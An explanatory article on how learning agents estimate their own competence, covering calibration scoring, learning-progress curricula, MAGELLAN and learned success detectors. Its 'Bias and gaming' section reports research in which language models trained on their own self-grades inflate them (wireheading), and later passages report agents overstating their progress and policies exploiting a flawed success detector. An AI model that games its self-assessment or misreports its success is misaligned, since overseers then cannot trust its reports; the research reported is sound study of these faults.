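# How learning agents can assess their own competence without external labels

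## What does it mean for a learning agent to assess its own competence?

A learning agent assesses its own competence when it estimates how likely it is to succeed at a task. The agent is a computer program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that acts in an environment and changes its behaviour with experience. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which training makes the actions that earned a numerical reward more frequent. Roboticists studied this kind of self-assessment in work on robots that choose their own goals. It now also applies to agents built on language models, which carry out long tasks by writing text, running code and calling software tools.

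A robot arm, for example, might be practising four skills: reaching for a point, grasping a block, stacking two blocks and opening a drawer. Reaching almost never fails. Grasping works seven times in ten and has done so for weeks. Stacking has improved from two successes in ten to four. The arm used to open the drawer nine times in ten but now succeeds only half the time, because training on blocks has disturbed the movements needed to open it.

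The arm can use numbers like these to choose what to practise next, since another hour of reaching would add almost nothing, and to decide whether to act or ask for help. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) analyses the second choice for a simulated robot that has just failed and must either act on its own diagnosis or put one question to a person. A correct repair carries a loss of 1 unit, a wrong one 11, and a question 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If p is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected loss is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so asking is better whenever p is below about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4 against 7.0), and one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8). Because p depends on the robot's own ability, a robot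 that cannot identify the cause from its force sensors should still ask, even if a better diagnostician might be able to.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and tests whether the agent asks for it. Frontier language model agents did this poorly, with pass rates falling from 75–89% when they had complete information to 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

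The last question is what the agent should report. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which a robot's forecast of its own capability helped operators decide whether to take over. If the robot reports a success rate of nine in ten for the drawer, the operator will make the wrong choice.

### Skill, competence, mastery and learning progress

A policy is the function that selects an agent's next action based on the current state of its surroundings. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so one network can serve many goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a compact description of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved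 it. A skill is a behaviour the agent can call up on purpose. Formally, it is a policy conditioned on a goal or, where nobody has specified a goal, on a skill code, such as an index number that selects one behaviour from a learned set.

Competence, written C(g), is the probability that the agent's current policy succeeds at goal g. For an agent that follows written instructions, *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) defines C(g) more precisely as the probability that the policy, from a given starting state, fulfils the instruction within a fixed number of steps. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) instead scored competence by the similarity between the point a robot reached and the point it aimed at, which gives credit for near misses. Psychology uses the word more broadly. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*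 (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) works with four facets: seeing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing well at a task, and growing in capacity. A success probability captures performance and, through its change over time, part of growth. It gives no credit for near misses, but anyone can compare it with outcomes and use it directly in a cost calculation like the one above.

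Mastery is competence above a stated threshold, such as a 90% probability of success. A handful of attempts is too few to estimate that probability well. For example, an agent whose true competence is 70% will still succeed in nine or more of ten attempts about 15% of the time.

Learning progress is the change in competence on a goal over a stretch of training. Ideally, an agent would use the future change, C after the next k episodes minus C now. Nobody can observe that in advance, so most methods use the change over the recent past instead. For the arm, learning progress is +0.2 on stacking, −0.4 on the drawer and about zero on reaching and grasping. The absolute value captures forgetting as well as improvement. Gaven and colleagues choose practice goals mostly in proportion to this absolute value, which would make the arm practice the drawer twice as often as stacking. The same rule would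 neglect grasping because competence there is not changing, even though the arm has not mastered it.

A competence near zero also doesn't show whether practice could help. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) separate feasibility, which is a property of the task, from success, which also depends on the agent. For example, even a highly skilled agent cannot recover eleven records if only five ever existed. They also found that an agent can recognise such an obstacle without responding to it properly. Before any tuning, their language model agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible or ill-specified tasks, but it stopped, gave the right reason and invented no result in only 26.

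### Why the assessment must be continuous

Every training update changes the policy, so an agent's past attempts were made by policies it no longer uses. CURIOUS, which Lintunen and colleagues describe, is a system for a simulated robot arm. It estimates competence as the mean of a fixed-length queue of recent trials, each scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. Shortening the queue makes the estimate noisier, but lengthening it includes more results from outdated policies. If competence rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 while the queue fills, the mean is about 0.4, even though current competence is 0.6.

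Skills also affect one another. Practice at grasping may improve stacking, but an assessor (the component that turns evidence into a competence estimate) will miss the gain if it updates its estimate only for the goal the agent has just practised. It will also miss the damage to the drawer. Regularly retesting every goal would catch both, but as Gaven and colleagues point out, this is impractical when there are many goals and impossible when the goal space is continuous. They instead use an assessor that generalises between similar goals.

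The agent estimates C(g) at the start of an attempt, but it gets more evidence as the attempt proceeds. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. To keep this estimate current, the agent has to detect setbacks. Yang and colleagues gave eight multimodal models (models that take images as well as text) 100 simulated household tasks and introduced faults along the way, such as an object dropping from the hand. Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. In one case, a model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress, but when the mop then fell, the model reported "no change" with 99% confidence.

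### Where the verdict comes from

The phrase "without external labels" covers different arrangements, depending on who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded. An external label comes from outside the agent and its task environment, such as a person's judgement that a robot arm's stack of blocks is standing, or the solution to a mathematics problem in an answer key. A goal check is a procedure within the agent or its environment. It might test whether the arm's block lies within two centimetres of its target, run an agent's software against tests, or verify an agent's formal proof with a proof checker. An intrinsic signal draws only on the agent's own outputs or internal states, such as its stated confidence or the agreement among several of its answers to one question.

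Many methods called "label-free" or "unsupervised" rely on goal checks. The agent that Gaven and colleagues trained receives a success-or-failure signal from its environment after every episode, and Hathidara trains confidence against the same kind of signal. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classifies both majority votes and program tests as unsupervised rewards for language models, then divides these rewards into intrinsic and external. "External" here means outside the model, which includes compilers and proof checkers but not human verdicts.

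He et al. argue that a proof checker does not weaken as the model improves, whereas an intrinsic signal is limited by what the model already knows. Five answers that repeat the same mistake, for example, agree perfectly. Goal checks still depend on human judgement. Someone chose the two centimetres, and a block can pass that test a moment before it topples. A test suite written by hand for a single programming task is close to an answer key. A goal check also gives its result only after the attempt, but decisions about practice, help and reporting need a forecast. Even an agent with a perfect check therefore has to infer its competence at the next attempt from the results of earlier ones.

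### How to score a self-assessment

An agent's forecasts of its own success can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the attempts that the agent gives a 70% chance should succeed. Discrimination is how well the agent gives higher estimates to successes than to failures.

Suppose three agents attempt the same 100 tasks and succeed at the same 30. Agent A estimates its chance of success at 70% on every task, and Agent B at 30%. Agent C estimates 60% on 50 tasks, which include all 30 successes, and 0% on the other 50.

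| Agent | Stated chance of success | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 tasks | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| B | 30% on all 100 tasks | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| C | 60% on 50 tasks, 0% on 50 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and success rate across groups of forecasts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The groups are often ten bins of equal width. Agent A has a single group, with a gap of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Agent C has two groups and no gap in either. For example, 30 of the 50 tasks it rated at 60% succeeded.

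AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For Agents A and B every pair is tied, so both score 0.5. Agent C has 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs, of which 1,500 are in the right order and 600 are tied, so its AUROC is (1,500 + 300)/2,100, or about 0.86.

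The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Agent A's score is 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.37. *Calibration in Context* (2026) breaks the score down into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the outcomes. With 30 successes in 100, the uncertainty term is 0.21. To this, Agent A adds 0.16 for miscalibration, Agent B adds nothing, and Agent C subtracts 0.09 for discrimination (measured here in squared units, not as an AUROC). Weather forecasters have used this breakdown for decades, but people who evaluate machine-learning models routinely look only at the total, according to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026).

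How much calibration and discrimination each help depends on the decision. If the 100 tasks are failures to diagnose, with the penalties Pathak and Krishna set, Agent A always acts and incurs an average penalty of 8.0 per task. Agent B always asks and averages 5.55. Agent C acts on its promising half, asks on the rest and averages 5.50, so nearly all the reduction comes from calibration. Doubling the penalty for a question to 6 lowers the threshold for asking to about 0.24. Agent B then always acts and averages 8.0, like Agent A, while Agent C averages 7.0, so only discrimination reduces the penalty.

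Real agents can resemble Agents A and B. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had language models review software patches that the same models had written. GPT-5.2 Codex forecast a 73% chance of success on average, but its success rate was 35%, with an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated to observed probabilities, cut the ECE to 0.01. It cannot improve how well the forecasts rank the patches, so in effect it turned an Agent A into something close to an Agent B. Yang and colleagues report a clearer example. After a similar correction, one model's confidence in its judgements of single steps fell entirely within one bin. The ECE was only 0.03%, even though the model's original confidence had barely separated right judgements from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53).

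AUROC can also overstate how well an agent assesses itself, because it depends on which attempts are compared. Confidence may be higher on successes because some tasks are easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the episode is near its end. In three simulated environments, Hathidara found that a predictor given only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of about 0.79 to 0.86. Comparing attempts at the same task and the same step removes the effects of task difficulty and timing.

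### Bias and gaming

An assessment is biased when it errs in a consistent direction, as Agent A's does. If the error is stable, a correction fitted on past outcomes will carry over to new attempts. Yang and colleagues tested this on held-out tasks, and a two-parameter adjustment lowered the ECE of all eight models on every type of judgement. Fitting the correction requires some true outcomes, which an agent without labels would have to get from a goal check or from an audit sample, a small random set of attempts whose results someone determines independently.

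Gaming is a different fault, which arises when the agent's reward depends on the assessment. Training then favours whatever raises the assessment, whether or not performance improves. This is a form of reward hacking, and it requires no intention on the agent's part. For example, an agent whose reward is the grade it gives itself can always get the maximum by grading its work 1, but gets less if it grades imperfect work accurately.

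Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, separated the two faults by experiment. They trained two small language models on three tasks and had them grade their own answers. In one condition, the reward came from an external measure of quality and the self-grade had no effect on it. In another, with the same prompts, the self-grade was the reward. On summarisation, self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.55 in the first condition and about 0.92 in the second. The 0.55 is an uncertain measure of bias, because quality was measured by ROUGE, which counts the overlap of words with a reference summary, and a ROUGE score of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of success. The comparison between conditions is more informative, though some of the increase probably reflects worse summaries, since quality fell to about 0.05 under self-graded reward,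 compared with about 0.20 for a model trained on the external measure with no self-grading. On sentiment classification, where the right answer is clear, inflation under self-graded reward was only about 0.20.

A correction fitted before such training would fail afterward, because the error grows during training. If every attempt ends up with a grade of 1, the grades no longer distinguish good work from bad, and rescaling them cannot restore the ranking. Intrinsic signals that involve no stated grade can fail in the same way. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

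## How can an agent track its mastery of goals it can check?

An agent with a reliable goal check must still estimate its current competence from past successes and failures, and it attempts most goals only a few times. Robotics researchers met this problem early, when they built robots that chose their own practice targets. Their methods need a stated goal, because without one there is nothing to check.

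### From distances to success rates

Lintunen and colleagues credit the use of learning progress to a 2007 paper by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, and cite related 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber. The early robots looked for situations where their predictions were improving fastest. Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer turned from prediction to competence in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, which introduced the SAGG-RIAC algorithm (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity). The robot picks a target, such as a position for its hand, tries to reach it, and scores the attempt by the negative squared distance between the target and the result. A miss of 10 cm scores −0.01 (in square metres) and a miss of 5 cm scores −0.0025. A miss within a set tolerance scores 0, the best possible score.

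The robot rarely aims at the same point twice, so SAGG-RIAC divides the space of targets into regions and pools the scores within each one. For each region, it takes a fixed number of recent attempts, sums the scores of the older half and the newer half separately, and divides the absolute difference between the sums by the number of attempts. If five misses of 10 cm come before five misses of 5 cm, the result is |−0.05 + 0.0125|/10 = 0.00375. Once a region has collected a preset number of attempts, the algorithm tries several random ways to split it and keeps the one that best separates targets whose scores are changing quickly from those whose scores are changing slowly. Typically, 70% of new targets come from regions chosen according to this measure of change, 20% come from anywhere in the space, and 10% lie close to the worst-scoring target in a region chosen by the same measure.

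Scores stay poor for targets beyond the arm's reach and good for targets the robot has mastered, so it soon stops practising on either. If a joint breaks, scores fall in regions the robot had mastered, and it returns to practise there because the method uses the absolute value of the change in score. Baranes and Oudeyer tested the method on a many-jointed arm, a four-legged robot and an arm holding a flexible fishing rod, and found that the robots learned more efficiently than when targets were chosen at random.

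Squared distance is an awkward unit, though. Improving from a 50 cm miss to a 45 cm miss adds 0.0475 to the score, over six times as much as improving from 10 cm to 5 cm, although the second change is probably more useful. Distance in metres also doesn't allow a fair comparison between reaching for a point and opening a drawer.

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) replaces the distance with success or failure. Its simulated arm has four families of goals, called modules: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking up and placing a cube, and stacking one cube on another. Each module has its own check. Reaching, for example, succeeds when the gripper comes within a fixed distance of the target. The agent keeps a separate queue of test results for each module and measures its learning progress as the share of successes among the last l tests minus the share among the l tests before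 them.

The agent then picks a module i out of N with probability

ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σ|LP|,

where ε is the fraction of choices made at random. Take the arm from the earlier example, with progress of +0.2 on stacking, −0.4 on the drawer and zero on reaching and grasping. If ε were 0.2, the arm would practise the drawer 58% of the time, stacking 32%, and reaching and grasping 5% each. The random share matters because a module that gets no attempts can never show any progress, and the agent would not notice if it forgot it.

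In one run, competence at picking and placing dropped after about 80,000 episodes, apparently because training on other modules had disturbed it. The absolute value of the measured progress rose, and the agent went back to practising the module. Colas and colleagues also tested recovery from a deliberate disturbance. After about 237,500 episodes, they shifted the position at which the agent perceived one of the cubes. Agents that chose modules by progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random, with ten trials of each. The agents also used the progress figures to decide which stored experience to train on, so the faster recovery cannot be attributed to better choice of practice alone.

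### How much a recent success rate can show

Suppose an agent has succeeded in 18 of its last 20 attempts at a goal. The observed rate is 90%, but its true competence could be much lower. The 95% Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. It gives a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the count, and works reasonably well even when the rate is close to 0 or 1. For 18 successes in 20, it runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, and the lower end is too low to establish 90% mastery. Raising the lower end to 0.90 takes 35 successes with no failures, or about 140 attempts at an observed rate of 95%. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) points out that robotics laboratories usually compare policies on only 20 to 30 real-world trials, which is too few to separate them with statistical confidence.

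Repeated checking makes an agent more likely to declare mastery too early. An agent whose true competence is 80% has about a 21% chance of scoring 18 or more in any one set of 20 attempts. Over ten separate sets, it has about a 90% chance of reaching 18 at least once. An agent that declares mastery the first time it reaches 18 will do so too early for many of its skills, and may then stop collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

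Learning progress is harder to estimate than competence because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. If competence stays at 50%, the success rates in two successive windows of 20 attempts will still differ by about 0.13 on average. The sign of that difference is random, so signed progress would average out to zero over many comparisons, but absolute progress would not, because taking the absolute value turns every chance fluctuation into apparent change. This error is about 0.07 when competence is constant at 90%, and zero when the agent never succeeds. A rule that favours absolute progress is therefore biased towards goals the agent achieves about half the time, even if it is learning nothing from them.

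Longer windows make improvement easier to distinguish from noise. If competence rises by one percentage point every ten attempts, learning raises the success rate by only 0.02 between two consecutive windows of 20 attempts, which is too little to detect against noise of around 0.13. Between two windows of 200, it raises the rate by 0.20, against noise of about 0.04. But the longer windows cover 400 attempts, and the change they measure is centred 200 attempts in the past, so the agent may have stopped improving since then.

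The same trade affects the estimate of competence itself, and a simple model shows where the balance lies. Suppose competence p changes by an amount s with each attempt, and the agent averages the last n outcomes. Old results put the average behind the truth by about sn/2, while chance adds an error with variance p(1 − p)/n. The expected squared error is then

s²n²/4 + p(1 − p)/n,

which is smallest when n³ = 2p(1 − p)/s². Near 50% competence, with a gain of 0.001 per attempt, the best window is about 80 attempts. If the agent learns ten times as fast, it is about 17. No fixed window suits both a skill that is improving quickly and one that has settled, and an agent usually has both at once. Colas and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own moving averages, which leave the agent practising modules it has already mastered and make it slow to notice modules it has just become able to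 learn. They suggest Bayesian estimators as a remedy.

An agent can estimate its success rate from practice without running extra episodes, but it usually adds random variation to its actions during practice to discover better ones, so the estimate understates what it could do without the variation. CURIOUS avoids this bias by setting aside 10% of its episodes as tests, on random modules and without the added variation. However, with four modules, each is tested only about once every 40 episodes, so a window of 20 tests covers about 800 episodes of training and includes outdated results.

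Tests also become impractical as the number of goals grows. Twenty attempts at each of 25,000 goals would take 500,000 episodes for a single round. Pooling goals into modules avoids this, but someone has to define the modules, and a module's average doesn't show which of its goals the agent cannot do.

### Predicting competence from the goal itself

MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues' method, replaces the separate counts with one learned function that predicts the probability of success from a goal's description. An outcome on one goal therefore changes the estimates for similar goals. The agent is a language model that acts in a text world, and the function uses a second, separately trained version of the same model.

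The predictor reads the same text that the agent sees at the start of an episode, which gives the instruction and the objects in the scene. The language model turns this text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network with one layer of 128 units turns those numbers into an estimate C(g). After each episode, the system stores the goal with its outcome r, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure. It keeps the latest 5,000 pairs and trains the predictor to minimise the cross-entropy

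−[r log C(g) + (1 − r) log(1 − C(g))].

If the agent succeeds at a goal seven times in ten, the average cross-entropy is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.76 for a prediction of 0.9. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule because its average is lowest when the prediction equals the true rate. The training samples favour recent pairs. The newest pair in the buffer is 5,000 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest, and half of all draws come from roughly the latest 1,500 episodes. This weighting is a softer version of the window described above, with the same trade-off between noise and staleness.

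To measure progress, MAGELLAN keeps the last 100 saved versions of the predictor's weights. It runs the newest and oldest versions on the same goal and takes the absolute difference between their outputs, |C_now(g) − C_past(g)|. Because both versions accept any goal description, the system can estimate progress on a goal it has never attempted. It samples goals in proportion to this estimate, except for a share chosen at random, which starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

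Gaven and colleagues built a test environment, Little-Zoo, in which the agent moves among objects, picks them up and combines them. For the easiest goals, the agent has to grasp an object. To grow a carnivore, it has to bring water to a seed, the grown plant to a baby herbivore, and the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. This takes at least ten actions, and the limit is fifteen. Each goal pairs an instruction with a scene, and 80% of the goals are impossible. Some are obviously impossible, such as grasping a rabbit when there is no rabbit. The agent has to know the rules to recognize that others are impossible, such as growing a coyote in a scene with no plant. Only about 0.1% of goals involve carnivores, or a few dozen in a set of 25,000.

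The first experiment compared estimates of competence over sets of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals, with eight random seeds. The reference values came from running 2,048 test episodes for each of five groups of goals after every 1,000 training episodes, or about ten test episodes per training episode. MAGELLAN needed no test episodes, and its error was similar to that of methods with expert-defined groups. However, the comparison used group averages, so errors on single goals could have cancelled out.

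In the second experiment, the agent trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals. With MAGELLAN, it reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories of possible goals (grasping, plants, herbivores and carnivores). No other method without expert groups did so. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered carnivores. The version with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the experimenters had put all the impossible goals into a separate group for it, which is help a real agent would lack. The mastery test used 64 goals per category. A single result of 58 out of 64 has a Wilson interval of about 0.81 to 0.96, so agreement across the eight seeds is stronger evidence for the finding than any one test.

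Goals the agent had never trained on were a harder test of the estimates. The errors below are the gaps between predicted and observed success rates, averaged over training.

| Goal category | MAGELLAN | Tracking each goal separately | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
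| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The 0.53 arises largely because separate tracking, the baseline, has no data on a new goal and assigns it a competence of 0. That estimate is far too low for grasping but correct for carnivores, which the agents trained with that method never learned to grow. Comparing 0.11 with 0.09 is more informative, and shows that the predictor recovered nearly all of what the expert groups provided. The predictor's error was largest on carnivores, the hardest category, where it overestimated how well the agent's skill would carry over to new goals. An agent that relied on the estimate would be overconfident about the skills it had learned last.

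Further tests suggest why the predictor works. When the language model's internal representation stayed fixed, the agent got no further than growing plants. When the policy and the predictor shared the same trainable weights, it got as far as growing herbivores. The agent mastered all four categories only when the two had separate trainable weights. With training, the predictor placed goals of the same kind close together and sorted many impossible goals by the missing object.

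Gaven and colleagues also replaced every goal with a new one at several points during training. When the agent was already improving on some goals, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals, and the agent kept learning about as well as it did using the method with expert groups. When the agent had stopped improving on all goals, MAGELLAN had nothing to carry over, and the agent found the next learnable goals sooner with the expert groups.

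The environment's own success function, which is never wrong, determines all these outcomes. The environment is deterministic and fully visible to the agent. The language model has only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to real-world open-ended learning.

### Goals with no successes yet

A method based on past progress cannot rank goals on which the agent has made none. If the agent has never placed a furnace or reached a dungeon, both goals show zero competence and zero progress, although one may be nearly within reach and the other far beyond it. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) examine this limitation in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* and point out that even an accurate measure of recent progress describes earlier versions of the policy and leaves out what practice on one goal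 does for the others.

Their method keeps absolute progress and adds two judgements, which a language model makes once, before training begins. For each goal, the model names other goals the agent should be able to achieve before practising that goal directly is likely to help. The goal's feasibility is a weighted average of the agent's current competence on those other goals. For example, when the agent learns to collect 32 pieces of wood, the feasibility of collecting 64 goes up, even though the agent has never done that. The model also judges which goals would help with which others, and the method gives more practice to goals that would help with many unsolved ones.

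The experiments used Craftax, a game world of exploration and crafting, with 256 goals described in text and five seeds per method. When all goals counted equally, absolute progress alone outperformed both uniform sampling and a rule that favours goals of intermediate difficulty. The added judgements sped up early learning but made little difference by the end of training. They helped more when the agent could reuse behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another, with mean success of 31.3% compared with 25.5% for absolute progress alone.

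The differences were much larger when only one goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, the full method succeeded 44% of the time at reaching the dungeon, 17% at collecting 64 pieces of wood and 79% at placing a furnace. The success rates with absolute progress alone were 2%, 0% and 0%. That baseline was at a disadvantage because it counted progress only on the target goal, so it had no signal until the agent made some progress on that goal. Most of the gain came from judging which goals help others, and feasibility added less. Measured progress is a poor guide to a single distant goal, though it still works well as a signal across a broad set of goals.

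Success on the first try understates the ability of an agent that adapts quickly to each new task. For such agents, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress by the change in performance after adaptation, so that progress means the agent has become better at learning the task. The paper leaves this idea for future experiments.

### When the check is itself learned

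A distance test can check whether a gripper has reached a target point, but it is hard to write one for a folded towel or a tidy table. Outside a simulator, a robot also often has no direct measurement of where objects are. Many systems therefore use a learned success detector, a model that takes an instruction and a recording of the attempt and judges whether the robot followed the instruction. This still avoids the need for a person to judge each attempt, but the detector can make mistakes.

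*Guardian* (2025) describes one such detector, a vision-language model trained to recognise failed robot manipulation. In tests, it recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones. It therefore mistook 24% of failures for successes, which is the false-positive rate that matters for estimating mastery. (*Guardian* gives a false-positive rate of 9%, but that is the share of successes flagged as failures.) *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains robot policies partly on imagined video, has a more accurate detector for simulated tasks. It recognised 268 of 276 successes and judged 468 of 500 attempts correctly overall, so it must have mistaken 24 of 224 failures for successes, or about 11%.

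If the detector recognises a share t of successes and counts a share f of failures as successes, an agent with true competence C will appear to succeed at a rate of tC + f(1 − C).

| True competence | Apparent, with *Guardian*'s rates | Apparent, with *GroundedDream*'s rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

False positives distort the estimate most when competence is low, because most attempts then are failures. With the first detector, an agent that cannot do the task at all appears to succeed a quarter of the time. Near mastery, missed successes outnumber false positives, so the estimate is too low. A detector that missed no successes but passed 24% of failures would overestimate every success rate below 100%. For example, a true rate of 87% would appear as 90%. Detector errors also make progress look smaller. With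 *Guardian*'s error rates, a real gain of 30 percentage points appears as 20.

If t and f are known, the agent can undo the distortion by computing (apparent rate − f)/(t − f). Both rates have to be measured on attempts with known outcomes, such as an audit sample, and they have to hold for the agent's own robot and task, which they often don't. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures it judges correctly, so chance is 0.5. The best model scored 0.77. Guardian scored 0.63, although its own tests imply about 0.84, and it did well mainly on the two sources from its own developers. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is properly seated, no detector scored above 0.60.

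Special training did not help the detectors cope with new sources. In Navasardyan and colleagues' tests, all five purpose-built detectors scored below the general models they were built from, though for two the gap was negligible. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer detector. The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% and an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out attempts by the type of robot it was trained on. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC fell to 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model it was built from.

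Plain accuracy can hide such weaknesses. Another detector, RoboFAC-7B, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it labelled 58 as failures, including 28 of the 30 successes. An agent that relied on this detector would conclude that it could do almost nothing. Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of a strong general model and saw the opposite tendency: it usually labelled doubtful cases as successes. They read only a small share of the errors and had no fixed protocol, so this observation covers one model and doesn't show how often the tendency occurs.

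Even an accurate average error rate is not enough if the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of failure. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a detector can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, so it needs examples with the wrong object or the wrong destination, or some other way to link its judgment to the instruction. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a general model for scoring robot attempts, found that a competing model often gave full marks in cluttered scenes when the robot handled the wrong object.

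In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found the same fault in Robometer. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of several. Robometer's success test passed 73% of the attempts that opened the right drawer and 89% of those that opened a wrong one. By this measure, an arm that always opened the wrong drawer would look more competent than one that always opened the right one. The fault was hard to see in the overall scores. On attempts by the untrained policy, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850, because in most failures the arm obviously achieved very little. Between successes and wrong-drawer attempts, the AUROC was 0.539, close to chance.

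The errors matter more once the agent trains on the verdicts. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer's score as the reward, success rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's true completion signal as the reward, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error. On a physical arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the true signal. Training changed the mix of failures, so a false-positive rate measured before training would no longer apply.

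*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) found that false successes also do more harm than false failures when language model agents practise in a simulated environment, where a model predicts the outcome of each attempt. Training depends on the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than other attempts at the same task. Correcting only the false successes removed 72% to 90% of the error in the advantage, while correcting only the false failures removed 9% to 25%. When the experimenters corrected half of the groups of attempts during training, the agent reached 60.5% with false successes corrected and 52.5% with false failures corrected, compared with 45.0% without corrections.

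Luo and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no labels. They rescored each attempt on images redrawn with every object the instruction did not mention back in its starting position, so an arm that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have achieved nothing. Training on this score raised success by 14.1 points but left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The method requires a way to redraw the scene with chosen objects moved, which a simulator provides. Cropping the images to the area that decides the outcome is easier, but in tests by Navasardyan and colleagues it raised the best detector's balanced accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

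## How can mastery be measured when no goal is given?

A robot arm in a new room may have no goals yet, so it can't measure its mastery by counting how often it reaches them. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent invents its own behaviours and learns to make them recognisable. The measure of success is how well a second network can identify which behaviour the agent is carrying out.

### A reward for being recognisable

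*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a widely used method in which the agent draws a skill code z at random at the start of each episode, such as a number from 1 to 50. The agent's policy takes this code as an input until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, takes the states the agent visits as input and estimates the probability q(z|s) that each code is the one in use. The discriminator learns from the true codes, which are not external labels because the agent drew them itself.

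The policy's reward comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For states S and codes Z it is

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Each H is an entropy, the average of minus the log probability, so

I(S; Z) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)],

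where E is the average over the codes drawn and the states visited. DIAYN fixes p(z) to be the same for every code. The other term, p(z|s), is the true probability that code z is in use when the agent is in state s, which is too costly to compute exactly. DIAYN substitutes the discriminator's estimate and gives the policy the reward

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

On average, this reward equals the true mutual information minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(z|s) and q(z|s), a measure of how much the two distributions differ that is never negative. On new episodes, a poor discriminator therefore makes the skills look less distinct than they are. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly close to another would soon enter states that the other visits.

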